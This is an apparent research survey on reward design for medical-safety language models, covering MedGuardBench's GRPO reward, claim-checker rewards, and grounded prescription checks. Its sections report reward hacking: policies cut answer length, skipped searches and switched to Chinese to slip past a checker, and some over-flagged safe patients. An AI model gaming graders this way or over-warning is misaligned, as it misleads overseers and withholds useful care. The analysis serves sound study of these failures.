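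Khosravi and colleagues made the scenarios by giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, the Drugs.com and DrugBank documents for one drug at a time. Claude first listed every contraindication, interaction and dose threshold in them, then invented patients to whom these did or did not apply.

The safe patients are the most carefully designed part. If all of them were healthy, a model could learn that any illness makes a prescription unsafe. The instructions therefore required every safe profile to contain something that might look like a problem, and asked for about half of the safe cases to be near misses, which resemble unsafe cases but are not. The suspicious detail could be:

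- a condition, allergy or drug that does not rule out the prescription, such as a penicillin allergy in someone prescribed ibuprofen
- an organ impairment too mild to require a different dose
- a danger that would apply at a higher dose, when the prescribed dose is already reduced
- a drug from the same class as an interacting one, when the documents do not list it as interacting

### The reward

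Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote an explanation for each scenario that goes through all 17 categories, and the policy learned to imitate these. Khosravi and colleagues then applied GRPO with a reward computed from the labels:

reward = verdict credit + category credit + bonuses − penalties

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 0.5 |
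| Category credit, one decisive risk | 1.5 if the policy marks that risk, plus 0.5 × F1 on the other categories |
| Category credit, safe case or several risks | 1.5 × F1 on the marked categories |
| Wrong verdict | Category credit × 0.25 |
| All 17 categories filled in | +0.2 |
| Correct verdict and decisive risk, in one of the model's three weakest categories | +0.3 |
| Unsafe prescription called safe | −1.0 |
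| Each marked category that does not apply | −0.3 |
| Verdict contradicts the marked categories | −0.3 |
| Answer too long | Up to −0.1 |

F1 is 1 when neither the label nor the policy marks any category, and 0 when only one of them does. Suppose the correct categories for ibuprofen in the 71-year-old are drug interaction, bleeding and kidney impairment. The rewards for some possible outputs, each with all 17 categories filled in, are:

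| Patient | Verdict | Categories marked | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71-year-old | Unsafe | The correct three | 2.2 |
| 71-year-old | Unsafe | The correct three and three others | 0.8 |
| 71-year-old | Unsafe | Allergy only | 0.4 |
| 71-year-old | Safe | None | −0.8 |
| 30-year-old | Safe | None | 2.2 |
| 30-year-old | Unsafe | Allergy only | −0.1 |

In the third row, the verdict is right for the wrong reason, and the reward is less than a fifth of the maximum. But the formula does not score the written explanation, so a policy that marks the right category loses no reward for justifying it badly.

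Khosravi and colleagues set all the weights by hand. After a first run in which recall (the share of unsafe cases flagged) fell and the policy marked too many categories, they added the penalties for missed dangers and for categories that don't apply. In the example, calling the 71-year-old's prescription safe scores 3.0 below the best answer, while the false alarm for the 30-year-old scores 2.3 below. This difference can push an uncertain policy towards warning.

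Khosravi and colleagues trained mainly on scenarios where the fine-tuned model's eight sampled answers disagreed or were all wrong. They also added about 1,000 difficult cases, some of which changed a single fact about a patient. When all eight answers in a group earned the same reward and it was below the maximum, the program replaced one of them with a correct reference answer so that the group still contributed to training. This happened in about 5% of groups.

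### Recall and false alarms

Comparing fine-tuned models with the same models after GRPO best isolates the effect of the reward. Khosravi and colleagues also tested replacing GRPO with training the model to write a field-by-field check before its verdict. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases wrongly flagged).

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Then field-by-field check | Then GRPO |
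|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% / 10.0% | 98.4% / 24.6% | 97.1% / 17.1% | 95.5% / 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% / 47.7% | 97.4% / 16.0% | 97.4% / 9.7% | 97.4% / 15.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 92.3% / 38.6% | 97.9% / 26.0% | 97.4% / 17.4% | 98.2% / 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% / 64.5% | 96.3% / 20.3% | 96.3% / 13.1% | 98.7% / 27.5% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 89.1% / 56.4% | 95.3% / 15.4% | 96.6% / 16.9% | 98.4% / 40.1% |

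With the same reward, false alarms fell by almost half for Qwen3-4B and more than doubled for ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google model for filtering harmful content. Of the 350 safe test cases, ShieldGemma wrongly flagged about 54 before GRPO and 140 after. Of the 12 models that Khosravi and colleagues trained, GRPO raised recall for ten, but it also raised the false-alarm rate for seven and lowered it for only five, so models often caught more dangers by warning more.

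Qwen3-4B's improvement also depended heavily on the reference answers. When Khosravi and colleagues ran GRPO without them, the false-alarm rate fell only to 19.7%, and the model missed more dangers, with recall dropping from 98.4% to 93.1%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 87.4% to 87.0%. With the reference answers, it rose to 91.5%.

The field-by-field check was more dependable. The model writes down what the doctor has prescribed and for whom, lists the relevant facts about the drug, and compares them with the patient's details. It gives the evidence for each category before marking it. It learns this format in one more round of fine-tuning without reward. False alarms fell for nine of the 12 models, and recall stayed above 95% for all of them.

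Khosravi and colleagues tested several explanations for this on Qwen3-4B. Another round of ordinary fine-tuning left the false-alarm rate at 26.3%, and putting the check in the prompt for the model to read left it at 24.9%. Training the model to write the check itself lowered the rate to 17.1%. A plausible reason is that the model must give evidence before it marks a category, so an abnormal test result alone is not enough. They acknowledge that the new output format may also have helped.

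GRPO did better than the written check on dangers that require several steps of reasoning, such as the risk of giving a cephalosporin (a related antibiotic) to a patient allergic to penicillin. For Qwen3-8B, F1 on allergies and adverse reactions was 43.7 after fine-tuning, 46.8 with the written check and 68.7 with GRPO. The written check usually helped more with doses, perhaps because the reward scores a category without scoring the arithmetic behind it. Nobody has yet reported a model trained with both methods.

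### Removing or swapping the profile

To see whether the models used the profile, Khosravi and colleagues left it blank or replaced it with another patient's at test time. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy, then its false-alarm rate.

| Profile | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 82.3% / 10.0% | 87.4% / 24.6% | 91.5% / 12.9% |
| Blank | 81.2% / 18.9% | 72.3% / 57.4% | 84.8% / 30.9% |
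| Another patient's | 61.8% / 47.1% | 66.7% / 64.0% | 78.3% / 40.4% |

With a blank profile, the trained models still flagged over 99% of unsafe prescriptions, but they also flagged many more safe ones. They had apparently learned to use the profile mainly to rule out dangers. The last row is harder to interpret because Khosravi and colleagues scored the answers against the original patient's labels. A prescription that is unsafe for someone with failing kidneys may be safe for the patient whose profile was substituted, so some answers counted as errors are correct. The row shows that the verdict depends on the profile's content, but not that it changes correctly.

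The blank profile had little effect on the untrained model, possibly because the prompt still contained a short description of the case. In the benchmark's published example, that description includes the deciding fact, that a 72-year-old man on warfarin also takes aspirin. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, an untrained safety model, was 79.6% with the full profile and 81.4% with a blank one, but it fell to 68.3% when Khosravi and colleagues removed every mention of the patient. Untrained models may therefore use patient facts more than the blank-profile test suggests, at least when a sentence points them out.

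In a separate comparison, Khosravi and colleagues trained six models without any patient information. Versions trained with patient profiles were 12 to 20 points more accurate, which supports including the profile in training. Part of this gap may come from the training material, because the models without profiles were trained to imitate explanations that mentioned facts missing from their input.

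### Results on real patients

The false-alarm rates rose sharply outside the invented scenarios. Khosravi and colleagues collected 1,618 pairs of a patient and a drug from three sources: the FDA's reports of side effects (FAERS), a national health survey (NHANES) and MIMIC-IV. Fixed rules labelled each pair using interaction records, the Beers Criteria, kidney function and similar information. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the version trained by GRPO in the right-hand columns:

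| Source | Safe patients flagged, untrained | Correct danger named, untrained | Safe patients flagged, trained | Correct danger named, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS | 37.9% | 1% | 74.8% | 90% |
| NHANES | 43.7% | 6% | 71.3% | 84% |
| MIMIC-IV | 58.8% | 5% | 90.4% | 90% |

The trained models flagged between 71% and 98% of safe patients. How often a model names the correct danger can also overstate its accuracy, because a model that marked all 17 categories for every patient would always name it. Most of the trained models marked two to four categories for each unsafe patient, and only 27% to 41% of the marked categories matched the labels. The rules record only the deciding danger, so some unmatched categories may be real risks. Khosravi and colleagues therefore treat the false-alarm rates as upper bounds and the precision as a lower bound.

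In another test, Khosravi and colleagues took pairs of drugs from DDInter and assigned every pair to the same healthy patient. After GRPO, Qwen3-4B recognized only 6% of the interacting pairs, even though it flagged most of the real patients whose prescriptions were safe. Noisy labels can't easily explain this result. The model seems to have learned to treat a complicated profile as dangerous, a shortcut that the near-miss cases were meant to prevent. The larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B recognized 33% and 43% of the interacting pairs. The researchers suggest that the synthetic profiles were simpler than real ones, which would lead the models to overestimate the risk to real patients.

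### How reliable the labels are

Claude wrote the labels used to compute this reward and the patient profiles they describe. Khosravi and colleagues first corrected the instructions using human annotations of 180 sampled profiles. Five medical students then reviewed 507 of the final scenarios, about a tenth of the benchmark. They wrote their own labels before seeing the existing ones and settled disagreements by majority vote with a senior reviewer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.98 on the verdict and averaged 0.84 across the categories.

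That agreement is much higher than the agreement among physicians who rate open-ended advice, which suggests that the labels usually follow from the profiles. Automatic checks and a second language model covered the other 4,494 scenarios, but no person reviewed their final labels. The DeepSeek explanations provided no further check, because the model was instructed not to question the labels.

The test also isn't fully independent of training, even though the test drugs were kept out of training. Claude wrote both sets of scenarios from the same instructions, so a policy could score higher by learning how Claude typically describes an unsafe patient. This may be another reason the benchmark results differ from those on real patients.

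The labels also omit the severity ratings in the references. Some interactions have different ratings in different references, so a label can depend on which reference Claude followed.

Some "safe" labels may be wrong because Claude could use only dangers that appeared in the documents. One kind of near miss is a drug that the documents don't mention but whose close relatives interact with the prescription. Sometimes the drug is safer than its relatives, and sometimes the interaction may be missing from the references. When an interaction is missing, the policy earns 2.2 for approving a dangerous prescription and −0.1 for correctly warning about the interaction.

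## Checking free-text claims, and scoring what no reference settles

MedGuardBench's policy fills in 17 fixed categories, so a program can compare its output with a label. A chatbot instead answers in sentences, which may mix a drug, a dose, a reason and some reassurance. Developers ground a reward for prose by using a claim checker, a model that labels each statement in an answer as supported, contradicted or left unresolved by a retrieved passage.

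### From sentences to labels

The grader splits the answer into claims, retrieves a passage for each, has the checker label them, and combines the labels into a number. Suppose the policy tells the 71-year-old on warfarin: "Avoid ibuprofen, because it raises your risk of bleeding with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer for you and doesn't affect warfarin. Your knee should settle within a week." With made-up confidences, the result could be:

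| Claim | Retrieved passage | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | NSAIDs increase bleeding in people on anticoagulants | Supported | 0.9 |
| Paracetamol is usually safer for someone on warfarin | Prefer paracetamol to NSAIDs in these patients | Supported | 0.8 |
| Paracetamol doesn't affect warfarin | Regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect | Contradicted | 0.8 |
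| The knee should settle within a week | Nothing about recovery time | Left open | 0.7 |

Labelling a claim this way is called natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before any checking begins. The second sentence of the answer contains a correct claim and a false one, so a grader that splits only at full stops has to give both the same label. Splitting can also remove the patient's details from a claim. A drug label supports "400 mg is a normal dose of ibuprofen", but that doesn't establish whether the 71-year-old should take it. For a patient-conditional judgement, the grader has to add the patient's facts to the claim or the passage.

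### A reward built from the labels

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used claim labels to train a policy with GRPO. Their reward is

R = r(1 + αφ) + P

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Match with a reference answer, from 0 to 1: 58% exact match, 25% word overlap (F1) and 17% length, with full marks for length at 80 characters |
| φ | Average over the claims of label value × confidence, where supported is +1, left open is 0 and contradicted is −1.5 |
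| α | Weight of the checker, set to 1 |
| P | −0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags, −0.3 if it is under 50 characters, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the answer about the knee has a word overlap of 0.2 with the reference and no exact match. Then r is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.167, or 0.217. The labels give φ = (0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.125, and P is 0, so the reward is 0.217 × 1.125 = 0.24. If r stays the same, the policy can raise this reward by making fewer claims:

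| Answer | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four claims | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| Without the false claim | 0.567 | 0.34 |
| Without the false and open claims | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Only the warning about ibuprofen | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The reward should train the model to drop the false claim. But the shortest answer scores highest, and it no longer tells the patient what he can take.

Ji and colleagues multiply r by the checker's term so that well-supported claims can't make up for a wrong answer. This works only if r is close to 0 for a wrong answer. In their formula, any properly tagged answer of 80 characters gets at least 0.167 for its length. Long free-text answers almost never match a reference exactly, so length provides about three quarters of r in the example. A wrong answer whose claims are all supported could get 0.33, more than the mostly correct answer with all four claims.

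### Four checkers in the same reward

The policy in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, which could search a collection of PubMed abstracts, textbooks and other medical texts before answering. The checker compared the policy's claims with the passages the policy had found, so the policy partly controlled the evidence used to grade it. Ji and colleagues trained it with four different checkers and tested each version on 1,479 questions. They measured answer quality with BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference written by a physician.

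| Checker | Method | Claims labelled supported | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3-8B | Splits by sentence and compares the probabilities a medical language model gives to the three labels | 0% | 0.599 |
| MedNLI classifier | Splits by sentence and uses a small model trained on labelled pairs of clinical statements | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini splits the answer and Meditron labels the claims | 75.8% | 0.565 |
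| GPT-4o-mini | Splits the answer and labels the claims | 86.1% | 0.591 |

Meditron labelled over 97% of claims neutral, the NLI label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. That made φ close to 0 for almost every answer, so a well-supported answer got no more reward than an unsupported one, and the checker gave the policy no training signal. Ji and colleagues note that the same model is accurate on balanced NLI tests, so testing only its accuracy would have missed the problem. They recommend monitoring how often a checker uses each label during training.

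Much of the collapse came from truncating the evidence, although they attribute it mainly to scoring by label probabilities. The system passed on only 256 tokens of retrieved text, often one or two sentences per passage. When Ji and colleagues raised the limit to 768, the share of claims Meditron labelled as supported rose from 0% to 35.7%. Using GPT-4o-mini to split the answer into claims added less than two percentage points. Using it to label the claims as well raised the share to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

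The policy trained with Meditron still improved on the untrained model, which had a BERTScore of 0.538. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the training setup, which they say taught the policy to produce complete answers in the required format. GPT-4o-mini later classified 80.1% of the claims in the same policy's answers as supported. The policy often wrote claims that agreed with the evidence, but Meditron could not identify them as supported.

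### Shortcuts under the strong checker

GPT-4o-mini gave a strong training signal, and the policy learned to exploit it. Each time Ji and colleagues changed the setup to stop one shortcut, another appeared.

| Setup | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as checker | Average length falls from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for very short answers added | Length recovers to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involve no search |
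| Bonus of 0.1 for searching added | 96.6% of answers involve a search, but length falls to 141 characters |
| Limit on searches and turns added | 64.4% of answers are in Chinese |

Shorter answers contain fewer claims for the checker to contradict. In one example, the policy's answer on whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease shrank to one sentence with one claim, which the checker marked as supported. The policy answered from memory instead of searching. Switching to Chinese probably increased the policy's reward because the checker's instructions assumed English, so the checker missed contradictions. Telling the policy to answer in English and retraining it removed the Chinese answers.

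None of these shortcuts makes the advice safer. A claim checker also allows the opposite shortcut, padding an answer with true but needless warnings, because each supported claim can raise the average score.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal is better than a strong one, because the policy trained with the MedNLI classifier avoided the shortcuts. But with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, the same classifier labelled 85.3% of claims supported and the shortcuts still did not appear, so a high support rate is not enough to cause them. GPT-4o-mini's instructions also discouraged neutral labels, which may have encouraged the policy to avoid uncertain claims. A second table in the paper gives the classifier's support rate as 80.1% in what seems to be the same setup. That would count as strong by Ji and colleagues' own definition, but the row closely resembles Meditron's results and may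 be a copying error.

### What a BERTScore difference means for safety

The moderate checker's advantage in answer quality was tiny, at 0.600 against 0.591. Ji and colleagues trained each version once and acknowledge that the gap could be noise. Changing α had a far larger effect, with the classifier's result falling from 0.600 to 0.531 when α was halved and to 0.545 when it was doubled. With all its fixes in place, the version trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 0.601. On another policy, Llama-3.1-8B, the moderate signal did worse than no signal, with the classifier producing 0.521 and the collapsed Meditron checker 0.597.

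Even a large difference in BERTScore would be weak evidence of safety. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, matches each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference, and averages the similarities. "Take ibuprofen with your warfarin" and "don't take ibuprofen with your warfarin" share almost every word, so they can score as similar although one is dangerous. A wrong dose changes only one figure in the text. A high score can suggest that an answer covers the same subject as the physician's in similar terms, but the metric gives no extra weight to the words that determine whether the advice is safe. No clinician rated the trained policies' answers.

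### Reading the passage correctly

A claim checker has to interpret the passage as well as retrieve it. The MedNLI classifier got 84.1% of its test pairs right, but those pairs came from patients' hospital records. Matching "the patient has a fever" with a temperature reading is a different task from deciding whether a dosing rule covers a 71-year-old with an eGFR of 42.

*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models use guideline text they are given. It used 33 questions about written exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder that follows a detailed manual. The models answered each question with the right passages, with a mix of right and misleading passages, and with only misleading passages. Most models got every multiple-choice question right but did worse on yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% and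 Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80%.

There were only ten yes-or-no questions, and the published scores do not separate the three kinds of passage, so misleading text may explain some of the errors. However, Potluri and colleagues report that errors persisted even with the right passages. In a review by a psychologist and a psychiatrist, no model got every reasoning question right. Many models answered that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists usually don't give specific feedback then, though they may comment on things like how long the patient wrote. The reviewers considered this a grey area, and a model that got it wrong on a test might still behave properly in a session.

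These models were answering questions, not grading answers, and newer models may do better. But a claim checker answers the same kind of yes-or-no question, with no list of options to compare, each time it decides whether a passage supports a claim. MedPRMBench tested grading more directly and found that Med-PRM, which also reads guideline passages, wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the correct steps. A claim checker with a similar false-alarm rate would penalize most careful answers for correct claims.

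### Combining checked and unchecked parts

Even a perfect checker would leave part of the answer unscored. It can compare a dose of paracetamol with the daily limit, but it can't look up whether a particular reply will frighten the patient, or whether the reply should begin with the bleeding risk or the pain relief. Some medical choices also depend on the patient's preferences. If paracetamol doesn't help the 71-year-old, he might consider an anti-inflammatory gel, which puts much less of the drug into the blood than a tablet does. References can describe the remaining risk, but he has to decide how much risk he would accept to walk without pain.

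A developer can have a judge model score these parts, then combine that score with the score for the checked claims. For example, suppose two made-up answers each contain two claims that a reference can settle. Answer A is warm and well organized and correctly warns about ibuprofen, but it allows 6 g of paracetamol a day, when the usual limit is 4 g. Answer B gets both claims right but is curt. Let c be the share of checked claims that are correct (0.5 for A and 1 for B) and u be the judge's score for everything else (0.9 for A and 0.6 for B).

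| Rule | Reward | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.3c + 0.7u | 0.78 | 0.72 | A |
| Multiplier | c × u | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |
| Gate | u if c = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | B |
| Abstention | 0 if a checked claim is wrong, otherwise no score | 0 | None | Neither |

With the weighted sum, a high score for tone makes up for an overdose. Raising the weight on c above 0.375 would put B first, so the ranking depends on a weight the developer chooses. The narrow margin can still matter, because GRPO's rescaling can magnify it.

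The multiplier ranks the answers correctly here, but in a long answer a dangerous error can have little effect on the reward. If answer A added eight correct claims to its original two, c would rise to 0.9 and A's reward to 0.81, well above B's, even with the 6 g dose unchanged.

A gate prevents this because one wrong claim removes the whole reward. GUIDER, the guideline method described earlier, uses a gate on the final answer. But a gate also makes the checker's mistakes matter more. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, a fully correct answer fails about 10% of the time with two claims and 40% with ten, which gives the policy another incentive to say less. The developer must also decide what to do with open claims. Blocking them limits the policy to what the search happened to find, while allowing them lets it invent details that no passage mentions.

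Abstention avoids rewarding a judge's guess, but here it leaves nothing to compare A with. The developer could send B to a clinician, though that is too slow for tens of thousands of answers. A narrower form of abstention drops only the judge's score and ranks the answers by c. That puts B ahead, but two answers that pass every check would tie, and training would ignore any difference in how they explain the choice to the patient.

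### How existing systems divide the work

Most systems mix these rules. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) combines a gate with a weighted sum. The policy must cite a retrieved passage for each claim in its summary of the evidence, and an NLI model checks whether the passage supports the claim. If support for any claim falls below a threshold, a correct final answer earns no credit and the policy also receives a penalty. The reward then adds weighted terms for relevant searches and strong support, and subtracts a weighted term for the number of searches. The reward doesn't score tone or priorities.

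The gate addresses a problem that Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose by about five points over the fine-tuned model, but the share of claims with a missing or unsupportive citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. In their example, a model recommends a suitable heart drug but gives its reduction in events as 38%, when the trial found 14%. The full reward cut the share to 4.7% and kept accuracy at 75.1%. GPT-5.5 judged whether the citations supported the claims, so the citation figures depend on how well it read the passages.

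In *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the policy reads an intensive-care patient's record and lists five possible heart diagnoses with reasons. The reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for valid formatting, 1 for diagnoses that match the recorded ones, and 2 for grounding. To measure grounding, an NLI model compares the reasoning with the patient's history and one other part of the record at a time, such as an imaging report or, when the system uses search, a retrieved passage. The grounding score uses the strongest result, whether support or contradiction. The check is patient-conditional because the evidence includes the patient's own facts.

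The grounding score runs from 0 for a clear contradiction to 1 for clear support, with 0.5 for neutral. In a simplified case where the matches are all right or all wrong, the total rewards are:

| Diagnoses | Grounding | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supported | 4 |
| Correct | Neutral | 3 |
| Wrong | Supported | 3 |
| Correct | Contradicted | 2 |

A wrong set of diagnoses with persuasive reasons therefore receives the same reward as a correct set whose reasons the record neither supports nor contradicts. For Llama-3.2-3B, adding the grounding term raised average grounding from 0.564 to 0.770 but lowered diagnostic F1 from 57.5 to 54.5. Both versions still scored far above the untrained model's F1 of 37.0. Gemma-3-12B improved much less with the full reward, from an F1 of 46.5 to 49.3.

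For EvidenceRL's reward, Tamo and colleagues use a program that matches diagnoses by the similarity of their wording, and they use a judge model only to evaluate the results. The judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches the program accepted, but the program recognized only 58.0% of the diagnoses the judge marked correct. The rest received no reward, often because the policy had used a different name for the same disease. A second NLI model also showed improvements in grounding, though smaller ones.

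*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more to a judge. A program checks the final answer to an exam question against a key, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applies 15 yes-or-no criteria to the steps before it. The criteria, which clinicians helped to write, follow the stages of evidence-based medicine, from asking a clear question to reviewing the decision. They include whether each cited claim matches its passage and whether the model has compared the patients in the passage with the patient in the question.

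The judge can check that last comparison against text, but under the trade-off criterion, a step passes if it names at least one relevant trade-off, such as benefit against harm. A policy could mention that ibuprofen relieves pain but increases bleeding, recommend it to the 71-year-old anyway, and still pass, because the criterion doesn't assess whether the policy chose well.

FaithMed limits the judge's influence by adding its score after GRPO's rescaling:

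advantage of a step = advantage from the final answer + 0.05 × advantage from the judge

If every sampled answer is correct, the first term is 0, and an advantage of +1 from the judge counts as only 0.05. GUIDER's reward lacks this protection because it combines the scores before rescaling. Adding the two parts after rescaling seems a sensible precaution when one of them comes from a judge.

Compared with training on final answers alone, FaithMed raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 41.0% to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, more than half of the gain came from one test of medical calculation, where accuracy rose by 17.5 points. It also met more of the judge's criteria, but it passed only 19.1% of those for reviewing the decision, which include trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model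 may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MR-RML, the method that relies least on looking things up. It uses language models to write medical questions and detailed criteria for the answers. For a question about giving a three-year-old both acetaminophen and a combination cold medicine, one criterion requires a warning that both products may contain acetaminophen and that the combined dose could damage the liver. The developers then collect poor, medium and good answers, with guidelines available to the model that writes the good ones. A strong judge model such as GPT-4 scores every answer, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings on each dimension of quality, such as accuracy or communication. During reinforcement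 learning, the policy's reward is the sum of the reward model's scores.

This sum mixes things a reference could settle with things it couldn't. A high score for communication can offset a low one for drug safety, as in the weighted sum that favoured the 6 g dose. Jin and colleagues also add a term to keep the medium answer's score between the other two and to prevent exaggerated gaps:

extra penalty = [loss(good, poor) − loss(medium, poor) − loss(good, medium)]²

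Each loss is log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. When the three scores are in the right order, the penalty shrinks as the gaps widen but never reaches zero, so it encourages wide gaps between neighbouring answers. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of limiting those gaps.

Jin and colleagues report that MR-RML raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's HealthBench score by 45%, to 62.7, and its score on the hard subset by 85%, to 44.7. A model judge also grades HealthBench, so part of the gain may reflect a preference that the two judges share. Once trained, the reward model scores answers without using a guideline or database. If the safe dose of a drug changes, the developers must make new examples and retrain the reward model, whereas a grader that looks up the dose needs only the new entry.

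## How many contraindications grounded checks catch

A grader can reward dangerous advice even with an up-to-date reference. The reference may omit the danger, the grader may fail to apply the right entry to the patient, or the advice may avoid one danger by creating another. Suppose the policy's advice is that the 71-year-old should stop taking warfarin so that he can take ibuprofen. This would avoid the interaction but take away his protection against blood clots.

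### Listed, applied and resolved

Studies of medication safety often report a single detection rate, but the number of patients who end up with safe advice depends on three shares:

- The listed share is the proportion of real dangers that the reference contains.
- The applied share is the proportion of listed dangers that the check retrieves and correctly applies to the patient.
- The resolved share is the proportion of flagged cases in which the advice is then right.

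With made-up rates, 100 real dangers could turn out like this:

| Stage | Rate | Dangers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The reference lists the danger | 80% | 80 |
| The check retrieves and applies the entry | 85% | 68 |
| The advice is then right | 60% | 41 |

The rates multiply even if the errors are related, because each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous stage. Recall is the product of the first two, 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. A perfect reference would raise the final number from 41 to 51, while raising the resolved share to 90% instead would bring it to 61.

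The share of dangers that the reference lists is the hardest to measure because it requires a list of dangers from another source. Researchers usually write test cases from a reference, so every danger in the test is listed. For example, the 240 unsafe cases that Khosravi and colleagues drew from side-effect reports all involved a major interaction, a drug on the Beers list or a drug that can harm a fetus. Most of their trained models reached a recall of over 95% on invented scenarios, but that figure therefore doesn't measure how well they catch unlisted dangers.

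A database can also omit a danger listed in the drug documentation it was built from. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, had language models extract facts from drug documents into a database. The models recovered 85% to 86% of the facts that a senior pharmacist had extracted.

The warnings that a hospital's software gives also depend on how it is configured. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* uses a simulation in which a physician enters orders for test patients to see whether the software warns about possible harm, and it explains how experts designed those orders. A later paper, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, uses the same orders to compare a fully enabled commercial database with the same product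 as hospitals run it. A developer who uses a hospital's checker as a grader should find out which alerts are switched off.

### Fixed rules and a grounded model on hospital prescriptions

Zhu and colleagues' system checks prescriptions that doctors have already written, so of the studies described here, theirs comes closest to testing a grader. Its database keeps doses and numerical limits in tables, and interactions and allergies in a graph. A language model divides the review into separate checks, and ordinary code writes the database queries. When a drug has many dosing rules, the program picks the one that best fits the patient, or a more general rule if none fits exactly. A language model then compares the prescription with the retrieved evidence and lists any missing patient facts separately.

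The researchers tested it on 100 inpatient records. Each record needed five checks: whether the drug had a suitable indication, whether the dose was right, and whether there was a contraindication, an interaction or a risk specific to a group such as people with kidney impairment. A senior pharmacist reviewed the records from memory and then again with the database. The second review found 37 problems in the 500 checks, and these became the answer key. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

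| Reviewer | Problems found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% | 45.9% |
| Hospital's rule-based checker | 25 | 23 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| Grounded language model | 26 | 9 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

The rule-based checker was a deployed system that the hospital had maintained for over 20 years. The grounded model found only one more problem than the checker did, so the model's main advantage was raising fewer false alarms.

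However, the two systems found different problems. The rules missed every true risk in special populations, while the grounded model found most of them. There were at most 12 such risks, since the rules found 25 of the 37 problems. Zhu and colleagues explain that the deciding facts, such as kidney impairment or frailty, were often in clinical notes and laboratory reports rather than in the database fields the rules could read. The totals also imply that the rules found at least as many of the other problems as the grounded model did. A developer could therefore gain from running both, using rules for facts in database fields and a language model for facts in notes and reports.

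The grounded model's precision was higher than the rules' in all five categories. It was perfect or nearly perfect for interactions, doses and special populations, but only 0.46 for indications. Many of the false alarms about indications came from routine hospital uses that aren't listed on the treatment's label. For example, nurses use saline (0.9% sodium chloride) to dissolve drugs and flush drips, and the model flagged it as a drug without a matching indication. The figures are consistent with six of 13 indication alarms being correct, in which case the other seven would make up most of the nine false alarms. A reward meant to catch contraindications could leave out the indication check and avoid most of the false alarms.

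The answer key is biased towards the grounded model because the pharmacist made it with help from the same database. If a danger was missing from the database and the pharmacist also overlooked it, the key lists the prescription as safe. The 70.3% is therefore closer to the share of dangers in the database that the model caught than to its recall across all dangers. With only 37 problems, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 83%.

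In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented over 1,000 faulty prescriptions that contradicted drugs' package inserts.

| Information given to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Selected database entries | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| The whole package insert | 57.6% | 76.5% |
| Nothing | 39.3% | 52.3% |

Supplying only the relevant entries helped much more than supplying the whole document. But recall on the invented errors with those entries was 25 points higher than recall on the real records, probably because each invented error contradicted a sentence in the source documents. A developer who validates a grader only on invented errors of this kind is likely to overestimate how many dangers it will catch.

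### When a warning no longer applies

A drug's risks apply only to some patients, so a check must also recognize when a rule does not apply. Hou, Liu and colleagues tested this with the MedPIC-Bench question set in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. In 284 questions, the patient is fixed. Another 183 are based on the same rules but change a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, so that a rule starts or stops applying.

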